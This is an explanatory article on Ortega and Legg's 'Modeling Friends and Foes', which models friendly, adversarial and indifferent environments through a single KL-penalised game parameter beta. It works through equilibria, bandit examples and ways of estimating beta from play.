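# Ortega and Legg's "Modeling Friends and Foes": inferring whether an environment is adversarial

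## The question and the model

In *Modeling Friends and Foes* (2018), Pedro Ortega and Shane Legg of the AI company DeepMind ask how an agent can tell from data whether its surroundings help it, harm it or ignore it. In this field, an agent is anything that chooses actions to get a payoff, such as a game-playing program or a robot. Its environment is whatever else affects that payoff, including other agents. Ortega and Legg answer by defining a game that the agent and the environment play once, in which a single number, β, sets the environment's attitude. The environment is adversarial if β is negative, friendly if β is positive, and does not react to the agent if β is zero.

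Ortega and Legg give two reasons for wanting to define friendly and adversarial environments. The first is that an environment may contain other agents. A football player has to anticipate both team-mates and opponents, and telling them apart helps the player avoid danger and achieve things nobody can achieve alone. The second is uncertainty about one's own model of the world. A robot trained in a simulator will meet a reality that differs from the simulation, and its designers may want it to prepare as if an enemy had chosen the differences, even if no enemy exists.

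The question had already come up at DeepMind in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), whose co-authors included Ortega and Legg. That paper presented a set of small test worlds for reinforcement learning, the training of agents by trial and reward. In one of them, a friend, a foe or chance hides a reward in one of two boxes, and the agent has to cope with all three.

"Modeling Friends and Foes" (2018) models attitudes, gives a way to compute how the two sides should play, and briefly discusses how an agent might infer β from experience, but it does not test a learner. Two other papers report learners that estimate this kind of parameter from play. Ortega, Kim and Lee (2015) ran one on bandits (repeated choices among options with uncertain rewards), and Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Bou-Ammar (2018) ran another on stochastic games, where the situation changes as the players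 act.

### Why "adversary" needs a definition

Game theory clearly defines an adversary in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. By the minimax theorem, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats as a central result, the best payoff a player can guarantee against the worst possible reply in these games equals the lowest payoff to which the opponent can hold that player. Assuming the worst of the opponent is correct here because the opponent benefits from minimizing the player's payoff.

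This hardly extends beyond zero-sum games, by a theorem of Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024) in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*. They call a two-person game adversarial if, whenever one player prefers one outcome to another, the other player has the opposite preference. If the players can randomise and care about expected payoffs, rescaling and shifting one player's payoffs turns every such game into a zero-sum game. In all other games, the two players' payoffs are not tied in this way. An opponent's move may hurt the agent only as a by-product of the opponent pursuing its own goal, and, as Ortega and Legg remark, it is then much less clear that the behaviour should be called adversarial. "Friendly" and "indifferent" are just as hard to define.

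Ortega and Legg avoid this difficulty by looking at reactions instead of preferences. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an opponent who plays out of habit, whatever the other side has planned, is indifferent, even if the habit happens to win. An opponent who learns of the plan and favours the moves that beat it is a foe, and one who favours the moves that lose to it is a friend. The plan here is the agent's strategy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its actions. Ortega and Legg call an environment reactive if its behaviour depends on that strategy, and not only on the action the agent ends up taking.

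### The objective

The agent picks an action x, the environment picks an action z, and the agent receives the utility U(x,z). A strategy is a probability distribution over actions; it is pure if one action has probability 1 and mixed otherwise. Each player has a prior strategy, Q, which it follows when it does not react to the other player, and a posterior strategy, P, which it follows after reacting. The agent's strategies are written Q(X) and P(X), and the environment's are written Q(Z) and P(Z).

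Ortega and Legg penalize a player for reacting by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over all actions of P·log(P/Q), where Q is the player's prior strategy and P is its strategy after reacting. The divergence is zero when P equals Q and grows as P moves away from Q. In natural logarithms, it is 0.37 for a change from a fair coin to a 90–10 coin, and 0.69 for a change from a fair coin to one that always lands heads. If P uses an action to which Q gives no probability, the divergence is infinite, so a player can't react with an action that its prior rules out.

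The whole game then sits in one expression:

J = E[U(X,Z)] − (1/α)·KL(P(X)||Q(X)) − (1/β)·KL(P(Z)||Q(Z))

The first term is the agent's expected utility when both players draw their actions independently from their posterior strategies. The second is the agent's penalty for reacting. The inverse temperature α, a name borrowed from physics, converts divergence into units of utility, and a larger α means a smaller penalty for the same divergence. The third term does the same for the environment, with β in place of α.

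The agent, with α positive, chooses P(X) to maximise J. If β is positive, the environment also maximises J, and the third term reduces J. If β is negative, the environment minimises J, and the third term increases J. Both a friendly and an adversarial environment are therefore penalised for departing from Q(Z), and the sign of β determines only whether the environment acts to raise or lower the agent's payoff.

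The size of β determines how far the environment can move from its prior. When β is close to zero, the factor 1/β is very large in magnitude and the environment can barely move. At exactly zero the expression divides by zero, so β = 0 has to be read as a limit in which the penalty for any departure outweighs any possible gain, and P(Z) equals Q(Z). Ortega and Legg use α = 0 in the same way to hold the agent's strategy fixed and observe only the environment's reaction.

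β multiplies utilities, so a value such as β = −2 is meaningful only relative to the scale of U. Counting payoffs in cents instead of dollars multiplies every utility by 100, so β must be divided by 100 to describe the same environment. In *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games*, Wolpert, Harré and colleagues (2010) note the same equivalence for a closely related family of games, where changing a player's inverse temperature has the same effect on play as multiplying that player's utility.

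### Best responses

Suppose the agent's strategy is fixed. Write U(z) for the utility the agent can expect if the environment plays z, that is, the sum over x of P(x)·U(x,z). The part of J that the environment can influence is

Σ P(z)·U(z) − (1/β)·Σ P(z)·log(P(z)/Q(z))

The probabilities must add up to one, so one attaches a Lagrange multiplier λ to that constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to P(z) to zero gives

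U(z) − (1/β)·[log(P(z)/Q(z)) + 1] + λ = 0

Hence log(P(z)/Q(z)) equals β·U(z) plus a constant that is the same for every z, and the environment's best response is

P(z) = Q(z)·exp(β·U(z)) / N_Z

where N_Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The second derivative is −1/(β·P(z)). It is negative for positive β and positive for negative β, so one formula yields the friend's maximum and the foe's minimum. It also behaves well at β = 0, where it returns the prior. The agent's best response has the same form: P(x) is proportional to Q(x)·exp(α·U(x)), with U(x) the utility the agent expects from x given the environment's strategy.

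Suppose, for example, that the agent always plays scissors, that a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and that the environment's prior assigns each move a probability of 1/3. The figures below are calculated from the formulas and are not published results. The last column gives the environment's optimum of J with the agent held fixed, which comes up again in the discussion of bounded rationality.

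| β | Paper (agent wins) | Scissors (draw) | Rock (agent loses) | Agent's expected utility | Optimum of J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.002 | 0.047 | 0.950 | −0.95 | −0.65 |
| −1 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 | −0.58 | −0.31 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 0.047 | 0.002 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

If the agent had mixed its three moves evenly, U(z) would be zero for every z, and the environment would stick to its prior whatever its β. The agent would be safe from a foe in this game, but it would also gain nothing from a friend and could not tell from the record of play which of the two it had faced.

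### Equilibrium

Each player's best response depends on the other's strategy, so the model needs an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each is the best response to the other. Ortega and Legg prove that one always exists. The map that sends each pair of strategies to the pair of best responses is continuous, and it maps the set of all strategy pairs, which is compact and convex, into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the map sends at least one pair to itself, and that pair is an equilibrium.

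For an adversarial environment more is true. With α positive and β negative, J is concave in the agent's strategy and convex in the environment's, which is what the minimax theorem requires:

max over P(X) of min over P(Z) of J = min over P(Z) of max over P(X) of J

It makes no difference which side commits first. Ordinary game theory guarantees this only in the zero-sum case, but here it holds for every degree of hostility, with J serving as the zero-sum payoff. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) uses the version in which both priors are uniform and both players are equally able to react. In that version, the equilibrium is also unique.

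Friendly environments can have several equilibria. Let the utility be 1 if agent and environment pick the same one of two boxes and 0 otherwise, with even priors and α = β = 10. Calculation gives three equilibria, in which both sides settle on the first box, both settle on the second, or both toss fair coins. J is about 0.86 in the first two and 0.5 in the third. Ortega and Legg describe the friendly case as a joint maximisation of J, which would exclude the coin-tossing equilibrium, but their formal definition of equilibrium allows it. Neither determines which box to choose, so a shared goal is not enough to solve the coordination problem. Wolpert and colleagues likewise found that in a classic coordination game the number of equilibria switches between one and three as the inverse temperatures vary, and that a tiny change can make the players' behaviour jump.

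The last of the three formal results concerns another sense of indifference. Define the net payoff of an agent's action as α·U(x) − log(P(x)/Q(x)), its expected utility times α minus a penalty for moving probability there. In equilibrium, all the actions the agent uses have the same net payoff, and the same holds for the environment with β. Ortega and Legg argue by contradiction that if one action had a higher net payoff than another, shifting a little probability towards it would improve the strategy. The result also follows from substituting the best-response formula for P(x), which reduces the net payoff to log N_X for every x. In an ordinary mixed equilibrium, the actions a player mixes have equal expected utilities, but here the expected utilities can differ because the penalty offsets the difference.

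Ortega and Legg find equilibria numerically by starting both players at their priors and repeatedly moving each player's log-probabilities a small step towards the current best response. Plain gradient steps on J were brittle, especially with α or β near zero.

### Bounded rationality

Ortega and Legg use a KL divergence to measure the penalty for reacting, though they allow that other measures would work. They take the KL divergence from the theory of bounded rationality, which studies decision-makers with limited time, memory or information. If one player is held fixed, J reduces to a free energy for the other player, which is expected utility minus a KL penalty divided by the inverse temperature.

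Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, had derived that cost from axioms. They treat a decision as a step from a vaguer state to a more specific one. They assume that the cost of a step depends only on the probability of the result, that the costs of successive steps add up, and that less probable results cost more. Only the negative logarithm of the probability, up to a constant factor, meets these conditions. They also give a simpler picture, in which someone draws numbered balls from an urn and keeps the highest. More draws bring a better result, but the gains shrink. The inverse temperature corresponds to the number of draws, and a negative value means keeping the lowest ball instead. In this picture, a foe with a large |β| has searched many options for the most damaging one.

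In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) say that a decision-maker with limited resources pursues its utility until those resources run out, without weighing its costs. It only looks to an outside observer as though it had been optimising a free energy. This avoids the odd result that a player short of resources must solve a harder problem, utility and costs together, than a player with plenty.

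Inserting the best response into the environment's free energy gives its optimum:

(1/β)·log E_Q[exp(β·U)]

Here U means U(z), and E_Q averages over the environment's prior. As β goes to minus infinity, the expression tends to the smallest utility the prior allows, which corresponds to worst-case planning. At β = 0 it is the ordinary expected utility. As β goes to plus infinity, it tends to the largest utility the prior allows, which corresponds to planning on full cooperation. For β near zero, the expression is roughly the mean utility plus β/2 times the variance, so variance makes an option less attractive when the environment is hostile (β < 0) and more attractive when it is friendly (β > 0).

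The same curve explains how one parameter can serve both of the paper's motives. Ortega and Braun read the formula in two ways. Applied to someone's actions, a very large positive β describes a perfectly rational actor and a very large negative one an "anti-rational" actor who always picks the worst outcome. Applied to someone's beliefs, the same values describe an extreme optimist and an extreme pessimist. A negative β can therefore stand for a real opponent, or for an agent's distrust of its own simulator. (There is a third reading, in which the KL cost itself stands in for an imaginary adversary; it comes from Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*.)

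### Reactions as information

Ortega and Legg also connect J to the idea of spying. Let D be everything the two players find out before they choose. Without D each plays its prior strategy; having learned D, each plays its posterior. Averaged over D, the objective becomes

E[U] − (1/α)·I(X;D) − (1/β)·I(Z;D)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Now β governs how much the environment can use of what there is to know. Suppose the agent in rock-paper-scissors secretly commits to one of the three moves, each equally likely. Knowing the move outright is worth 1.58 bits. By calculation, an environment with β at 1 or −1 acts on 0.38 bits of that, and one with β at 3 or −3 on 1.29 bits. Friend and foe need equally good intelligence.

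Under this reading, each prior must equal the average of the player's posteriors over all values of D. In the one-shot game, the modeller may choose the priors freely, so this reading covers only some of the games that J can describe.

### Quantal response equilibrium

This equilibrium is closely related to the quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced to economics in 1995. In it, players make mistakes, but the more payoff a mistake loses, the rarer it is. In the most common form, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its expected payoff times a rationality parameter. This is the best-response formula above with a uniform prior, so Ortega and Braun describe quantal response as a special case of their model. Ortega and Legg relate it to the case of positive inverse temperatures. The adversarial case also fits if the environment's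 payoff is written as −U, as in the zero-sum equilibrium that Virk and colleagues study. In recent machine learning research, *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a test on a small counting game, in which a learning algorithm with KL and entropy terms converged to the quantal response equilibrium.

Quantal response equilibrium gives each player its own utility function. Ortega and Legg use only the agent's, and the sign of β determines whether the environment tries to raise or lower it. This lets a single number represent the environment's attitude, but it is also the model's most restrictive assumption. A scale from foe to friend can't properly represent an environment whose goals are neither aligned with the agent's nor opposed to them, which is the case in most games that aren't zero-sum.

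### What β measures

β also does not show why an environment reacts as it does. Suppose a real opponent cares about hurting the agent to a degree k, so that its own utility is −k·U, and suppose its ability to react is s. Its best response is then proportional to Q(z)·exp(−s·k·U(z)), which is the formula above with β = −s·k. Because only the product s·k appears, a determined but clumsy enemy behaves identically to a skilled but half-hearted one with the same product, and the agent cannot tell them apart however long it watches them play this game. Virk and colleagues meet the same ambiguity when they try to recover payoffs from behaviour, since a highly rational player with little at stake looks the same as an erratic one with a great deal at stake. They resolve it by assuming that the overall size of the payoffs is known. An agent would need a similar outside fact to know how dangerous its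 opponent would be if it tried harder.

An environment can harm the agent without being adversarial. One with β = 0 and a prior that favours bad outcomes can do more harm than a weak foe with a mild prior, and will keep doing so whatever the agent plans. If the agent never changes its strategy, the two may even produce the same data, because any behaviour is compatible with β = 0 and a suitable prior. The agent can distinguish them only by changing its strategy and seeing whether the environment's behaviour changes in response.

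## Bandits that help or hinder: how the best strategy changes

Ortega and Legg illustrate reactive environments with a two-armed bandit. In each of 1,000 rounds, the bandit secretly places one reward behind one of the arms, and the agent earns 1 if it pulls that arm and nothing otherwise. They compare choosing an arm by a fair coin toss every round with pulling arm 1 for the first 500 rounds and arm 2 for the last 500. Both strategies use each arm about equally often, so they should earn about the same from a bandit that doesn't react to the agent's strategy.

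The four bandits in the experiment differ only in β. They share a prior strategy that puts the reward behind arm 1 with probability 0.4 and behind arm 2 with probability 0.6. Ortega and Legg set α to 0, so the agent does not react, and each bandit plays its best response. They treat the fixed rule as two pure strategies, one for each block of 500. They plotted average rewards from simulated rounds, whereas the table gives expected rewards per pull, calculated from the best-response formula.

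| Bandit | β | Random play | Block on arm 1 | Block on arm 2 | Fixed rule overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, indifferent | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| B, friendly | 1 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| C, adversarial | −1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| D, very adversarial | −2 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

In the first block, for example, bandit B puts the reward behind arm 1 with probability 0.4·e/(0.4·e + 0.6), or 0.64. Random play makes all four bandits look alike, as an even mixture did in rock-paper-scissors. The fixed rule makes them easy to tell apart, because chance shifts an average over 1,000 rounds by only about 0.016.

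If the bandit ignores the agent's strategy, the two arms' average rewards must add up to about 1, because the reward is always behind exactly one arm. Under the fixed rule, they add up to about 1.4 for bandit B, 0.6 for C and 0.3 for D.

These effects occur only if the bandit knows which block it is in. If it knew only that the agent pulls each arm half the time, it would have nothing to react to. The simulated bandits follow the model's formula, so the experiment illustrates the definition of attitude but does not test whether real opponents behave this way.

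### Letting the agent react

Now suppose the agent is fully rational (α very large) and can also react. Against the indifferent bandit, it pulls arm 2 every time and earns 0.6. The figures for the other bandits are again calculations.

Against bandit C, pulling only arm 2 would earn 0.36, because the bandit would move the reward to arm 1. The agent would then want to switch, and the bandit would follow. They come to rest only where the bandit places the reward behind each arm with probability 0.5, so that the agent has no reason to prefer either. If p is the probability that the agent pulls arm 1, this requires

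0.4·exp(−p) = 0.6·exp(−(1 − p))

which gives p = (1 − log 1.5)/2, or about 0.30. The agent earns 0.5. It pulls arm 1 less than half the time because the bandit's prior already favours arm 2, and it takes some extra pulling of arm 2 to push the bandit back to an even split. Against bandit D the share of arm 1 rises to 40%, and it approaches 50% as β goes to minus infinity. A weak enough foe doesn't change the agent's play at all. Until β falls below about −0.41, arm 2 remains the better arm even after the bandit has reacted, and the agent sticks with it.

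Against the friendly bandit B, the agent does best by always pulling arm 2, which earns 0.80.

"Best" here means best for J, which differs slightly from the agent's reward because, in the adversarial case, J also counts the foe's penalty for reacting as a gain. If the agent committed to pulling arm 1 40% of the time against bandit C and let the bandit respond, it would earn 0.51 instead of the 0.50 it earns in equilibrium, but J would fall from 0.520 to 0.515. The difference is small in this game, but an agent that cares only about reward, and whose opponent does learn its strategy, should not assume that the equilibrium strategy earns the most.

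### Why a foe rewards mixing and a friend rewards predictability

If the environment never reacts, the agent has no need to randomise. Its expected payoff is then linear in the probabilities that make up its strategy, so a pure strategy always achieves the maximum, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out.

If the environment answers the agent's strategy, the value of that strategy is the environment's optimum of J:

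(1/β)·log E_Q[exp(β·U(z))]

where U(z) is the agent's expected utility when the environment plays z. For any one answer by the environment, J is a straight line in the agent's strategy (leaving aside the agent's own penalty). A friend always picks the answer with the highest line, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines is convex. A foe picks the lowest, and the lower edge is concave. A convex function has its maximum at an end of its range, which here means a pure strategy, while a concave one can peak in the middle.

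Against the two-armed bandit C, the formula gives 0.29 for always pulling arm 1, 0.48 for always pulling arm 2, and 0.52 for the 30–70 mixture, so mixing is the best of the three. Against bandit B, it gives 0.52, 0.71 and 0.56 for the same strategies, so mixing is worse than always pulling arm 2.

The benefit of randomising is easiest to see against an unlimited foe. *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (2025) gives a small example in which a player who can't randomise faces a worst-case payoff of −M whichever action it takes. Tossing a fair coin to choose the action raises the worst case to zero.

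These results depend on the environment reacting to the agent's strategy rather than its action. *Balancing Two-Player Stochastic Games with Soft Q-Learning* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Bou-Ammar, 2018) applies the same formula to each of the agent's actions separately. Against bandit C, this gives the two arms values of 0.29 and 0.48, so a fully rational agent always pulls arm 2. Mixing the arms no longer adds value, just as it wouldn't if the bandit placed the reward after the agent chose an arm. Randomising can also fail to help for other reasons. *Friend or Foe* (2025) studies a designer who delegates to an AI of unknown alignment. There, randomising only averages the payoffs of two rules, so the designer can do as well without it.

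An agent with a small α still mixes, because its own penalty keeps it near its prior strategy. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) shows that such a penalty also hedges the policy against a certain set of worst-case changes to its rewards.

### Computing the equilibrium

When both sides react, it is rarely possible to find the equilibrium by hand. The iterative algorithm that Ortega and Legg use stores a log-probability L for every action. Each step first updates the agent:

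new L(x) = (1 − η)·L(x) + η·(log Q(x) + α·U(x))

The expression in the last bracket is the logarithm of the agent's best response, up to a constant. The step size η, a small positive number, controls how far the agent moves towards that best response. The algorithm then exponentiates the new values and rescales them so that they add up to one. Next, it updates the environment's strategy in the same way, using β in place of α and responding to the agent's new strategy. If the values stop changing, the players have reached an equilibrium.

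Plain gradient steps were probably brittle for α or β near zero because the gradient of J contains the factors 1/α and 1/β, so a tiny departure from the prior produces a very large slope. The iterative algorithm multiplies by α and β instead of dividing by them, and when either is zero, it leaves the corresponding player at its prior.

Gradient methods also struggle when two players have opposed goals, because the players' strategies tend to cycle. *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022) notes that without a penalty term, plain gradient steps cycle or diverge at any step size. A learner that can represent only pure strategies also cycles in the simplest hostile game. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes how it moves through the four combinations of actions for as long as training lasts, and warns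 that a flat learning curve in such a run is a sign of cycling, not convergence.

Ortega and Legg demonstrate their algorithm on the two-armed bandit matching game with strongly opposed priors, starting the agent at 90% on arm 1 and the environment at 10%. With α = 10 and β = −10, the calculated equilibrium is 42% for the agent and 37% for the environment. Their hardest setting has α = 20, β = −20 and a step size of 0.1. Taking turns matters in this setting because, near the equilibrium, alternating updates shrink the error by about 10% per step, while simultaneous updates of the same size would enlarge it by about a third.

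Ortega and Legg do not prove that their algorithm converges. Sokota and colleagues later studied magnetic mirror descent, an update of the same form that replaces the prior with a fixed "magnet" strategy. They proved that if both players use it in a zero-sum game with small enough steps, they approach the equilibrium exponentially fast. Their players update simultaneously, so the theorem doesn't cover the 2018 algorithm exactly, but it makes the algorithm's good behaviour against foes much less surprising. *NashDreamer* (2026) uses magnetic mirror descent to train agents for games with hidden information. The penalty is a drawback there because, with a fixed magnet, the method stops at a quantal response equilibrium, which an unrestricted opponent can exploit to some extent. In Ortega and Legg's model the penalties describe real limits on the players, so this equilibrium is the one they want.

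### Several equilibria with a friend

Against a foe, there is only one equilibrium whatever the priors, because the concavity and convexity of J are strict when α and β are finite. Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, prove a similar result for networks of competing players with uniform priors. They show that a smoothed form of Q-learning, a standard method of learning the value of actions, always reaches the same equilibrium if every player explores at least a little.

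With a friend this can fail, as in the earlier example with two boxes and three equilibria. The matching game with uniform priors shows exactly when. Let p and q be the probabilities that the agent and the environment choose arm 1, and write a = 2p − 1 and b = 2q − 1, so that zero means an even split. The best responses become

a = tanh(α·b/2) and b = tanh(β·a/2)

The even split always solves both equations. Substituting the second into the first gives a curve for a that has slope αβ/4 at zero and flattens as a moves away from zero. If αβ is at most 4, the even split is the only solution. If αβ is above 4, there are two more solutions, one favouring each arm. If β is negative, the curve slopes downwards and the even split is again the only solution.

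The change is quick once it begins. With α = β = 2, each player splits its choices evenly between the arms. At 2.2, both can settle on choosing the same arm 75% of the time, and at 3, 93% of the time. In *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, Kianercy and Galstyan (2011) likewise found that when a game has several Nash equilibria, the outcome of learning can change drastically at critical exploration rates.

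With a friend, unlike with a foe, the agent may therefore settle on a worse equilibrium than it needs to. In Bandit B, if a rational agent always pulls arm 1, the bandit places the reward there 64% of the time, and the agent has no reason to switch, although arm 2 would eventually yield 0.80. The outcome can even depend on the solver. In Ortega and Legg's friendly demonstration (α = β = 10, with the opposed priors), the equilibria on the two arms have the same J, about 0.76. By calculation, both players end up on arm 2, the environment's favourite, only because the agent updates first and so is the first to adapt to the other player.

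The agent can escape the worse equilibrium by choosing arms with a coin toss for a while. Bandit B then goes back to its prior, which favours arm 2, and the agent follows it there when it starts reacting again. This works because the two share a utility. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, show that exploration can backfire when players do not. In their version of the stag hunt, two players get 3 each if they hunt a stag together and 1.5 each if they both hunt hares, but a lone stag hunter gets nothing. If either player explores enough for a time, both end up hunting hares and continue to do so after the exploration stops.

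### Four arms that differ in variance

In the second experiment, the best arm to pull depends on the bandit's attitude. Ortega, Kim and Lee (2015), in *Reactive bandits with attitude*, had already solved this analytically for Gaussian rewards, and Ortega and Legg wanted to reproduce the effect in their own model. They use four arms whose mean payoffs rise in equal steps from −0.2 to 0.2 while the standard deviations fall from 2 to 1, so the arm with the highest mean is also the most predictable. They keep the agent close to rational, with α = 30, and vary β from −3 to 3.

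When β is near 0, the agent mostly pulls the arm with the highest mean. As β becomes negative, the bandit lowers the payoffs of the arms the agent prefers, so the agent spreads its pulls across several arms. As β becomes positive, the agent commits to a single arm, but it increasingly favors arms with higher variance, even though their means are lower.

For the same KL penalty, a friend can raise the mean of a more variable arm further, and a foe can lower it further. Moving the mean of a Gaussian by a distance d produces a KL divergence of d²/(2σ²), so a shift of 1 produces a divergence of 0.5 on the most predictable arm but only 0.125 on the most variable one.

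If the arms are independent and their Gaussians are not truncated, the agent's problem has a simple form. Suppose that it pulls arm i with probability p_i, and that this arm has mean μ_i and variance σ_i². The bandit chooses all four payoffs r_i, so the agent's expected utility is Σ p_i·r_i. For a Gaussian, log E[exp(t·r)] equals t·μ + t²·σ²/2. Setting t = β·p_i for each arm, adding up and dividing by β gives the value of the agent's strategy:

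Σ p_i·μ_i + (β/2)·Σ p_i²·σ_i²

The first sum is the ordinary expected payoff. The squared probabilities in the second sum favour concentrating on a few arms when β is positive and spreading pulls across arms when β is negative. In equilibrium, the bandit shifts the mean of arm i by β·p_i·σ_i², in proportion to both the arm's variance and the probability that the agent pulls it.

For a fully rational agent, maximising this expression gives the following shares of pulls:

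| Arm | Mean | Standard deviation | Share at β = −2 | Share as β → −∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | 2.00 | 8% | 12% |
| 2 | −0.07 | 1.67 | 14% | 17% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 1.33 | 26% | 26% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 52% | 46% |

When the agent plays its best strategy at β = −2, the foe pushes every arm down to the same expected payoff of about −0.85. This is still better than pulling only arm 4, which would give −1.8, or spreading the pulls evenly, which would give about −1.2. The agent starts to mix once β falls below about −0.13 and uses all four arms below about −0.6. For an extreme foe, the means no longer matter, and each arm's share of the pulls is proportional to 1/σ². Ortega and colleagues show that, in their own model, the solution for a fully adversarial bandit is the Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game.

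When the bandit is friendly, the best strategy is pure, meaning the agent always chooses the same arm, and arm i is worth μ_i + (β/2)·σ_i². Arm 4 is best until β reaches about 0.27, when arm 1, which has the lowest mean and the highest variance, overtakes it. Arms 2 and 3 are never best. The poster for *Reactive Bandits with Attitude* reports the same limit, in which the agent chooses the highest-variance arm.

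Ortega and Legg truncated and discretized their Gaussians, which limits how far the bandit can move an arm, so the switches in their results may not fall at exactly these values. The limit matters most when the bandit is strongly friendly. Without truncation, a bandit with β = 2 would raise the mean of arm 1 from −0.2 to 7.8.

Here too the agent can get stuck. When β is 0.1 or higher, always pulling the same arm is an equilibrium, whichever of the four arms it is, because the friend improves only the arm that the agent uses. An agent that has settled on arm 4 cannot tell from the other arms' payoffs how good they could become if it used them.

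*Multiplayer Bandit Learning, from Competition to Cooperation* (Brânzei and Peres, 2019) also links cooperation with a preference for the uncertain arm, but for a different reason. Two players choose among the same arms, and a parameter between −1 and 1 sets how much each values the other's reward. Competing players explore a risky arm less than a single player would, and cooperating players explore it more. The risky arm attracts players because of what they can learn from it, not because anyone changes the payoffs.

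In Ortega and Legg's bandit, an agent that misjudges β earns less reward even when the environment is friendly. With untruncated Gaussians and β = 0.5, an agent that assumes the environment is indifferent pulls arm 4 and earns 0.7 per round, while one that recognises it as friendly pulls arm 1 and earns 1.8.

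## Estimating the parameter from play

So far the agent has known β, but Ortega and Legg also sketch how it could learn β from experience. For any β, any environment prior Q(Z) and any strategy of the agent, the best-response formula gives the probability of each environment action z. The agent can therefore start with a probability for each combination of β and Q(Z), multiply it after every round by the probability that the combination gave to the observed z, and rescale the results to sum to 1. This is Bayes' rule with the best-response formula as the likelihood.

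The agent could pick its next strategy with Thompson sampling. It draws one combination at random according to its current beliefs, plays the best strategy for that combination, observes the result and updates those beliefs. As the agent becomes more confident, it goes from trying many different strategies to mostly repeating one.

The model describes a one-shot game, so learning over many rounds needs a further assumption, which Ortega and Legg call stationarity. β and Q(Z) must stay the same, and the environment must respond to the agent's current strategy in every round. A foe that plans ahead violates this assumption, since it could act indifferent while the agent is testing it and do its damage later. An environment that is learning about the agent also violates it.

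### How much a round reveals

The two-armed bandit shows what makes β hard to learn. The figures here are calculations from the best-response formula, not published results. After each pull the agent knows where the reward was, because a miss means it was behind the other arm. If the agent pulls arm 1 with probability p, the formula becomes

log(P(z1)/P(z2)) = log(Q(z1)/Q(z2)) + β·(2p − 1)

This is a straight line in 2p − 1. The bandit's prior sets its intercept, and β is its slope. If the agent knows the prior, the Fisher information about β, a standard measure of how much one observation can reveal about a parameter, is

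P(z1)·P(z2)·(2p − 1)²

which is also the variance of U(z), the agent's expected utility for each placement of the reward. At p = 0.5 it is zero, which is why random play made all four bandits look alike. An agent that hedges evenly in case it faces a foe learns nothing about whether it needs to.

The table compares four strategies for telling the adversarial bandit C (β = −1) from the indifferent bandit A, when the agent knows their shared prior. It gives the number of rounds after which the evidence favours the true bandit by 20 to 1 on average.

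| Agent's strategy | Rounds if the bandit is C | Rounds if it is A | Reward per round from C | Reward per round from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always arm 1 | 32 | 28 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Always arm 2 | 25 | 24 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 30–70 mixture | 147 | 149 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Coin toss | never | never | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Always pulling arm 2 is the best test. If the bandit is indifferent, arm 2 is the right choice anyway, so the agent loses no reward by testing. If the bandit is C, the agent earns about 0.14 less per round than it would with its equilibrium strategy (the 30–70 mixture), or 3.6 less over 25 rounds.

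An agent that always plays its equilibrium strategy learns β slowly. Against a stronger foe, the agent mixes more evenly, and the information per round falls in proportion to 1/β². Measuring β to within 10% takes about 2,400 rounds for any foe strong enough to make the agent mix.

All this assumes that the agent knows the bandit's prior. If it doesn't, it can't tell a hostile bandit from an indifferent one with poor odds until it changes strategy. For example, if the agent always pulls arm 1, bandit C behaves exactly like an indifferent bandit with a 20% prior on that arm.

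Once the agent changes strategy, its ignorance of the prior matters little. If it divides its rounds equally between always pulling arm 1 and always pulling arm 2, about 28 rounds are enough to favour bandit C by 20 to 1 over the best-fitting indifferent bandit. The 1,000 rounds of the fixed rule in Ortega and Legg's experiment would give an estimate of β for bandit C with a standard error of about 0.07.

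A friendly environment can also go undetected. An agent that keeps pulling arm 1 of the friendly bandit B may attribute its 64% success rate to an indifferent bandit with a 64% prior, and then it has no reason to explore further. *Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013) gives two conditions for a Thompson sampling agent to converge. The agent must be able to recover from early mistakes, and hypotheses that end up predicting the same observations must imply the same policy. Bandit B and the indifferent bandit violate the second condition as long as the agent pulls only arm 1.

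Thompson sampling avoids this problem. An agent that still gives bandit B some probability will occasionally sample B and pull arm 2, which an agent that always acts on its single best estimate never does. If the bandit is B, about seven such pulls favour it by 20 to 1.

### Testing for a reaction without estimating β

Ortega and Legg suggest another test that detects whether an environment is reactive without estimating β. Let π stand for the agent's strategy, x for the action it took and z for the environment's action. If the environment responds only to actions, or to nothing at all, then knowing π doesn't help predict z once x is known, so the conditional mutual information I(π; z | x) is zero. If it is positive, Ortega and Legg conclude that the environment has access to the agent's private strategy.

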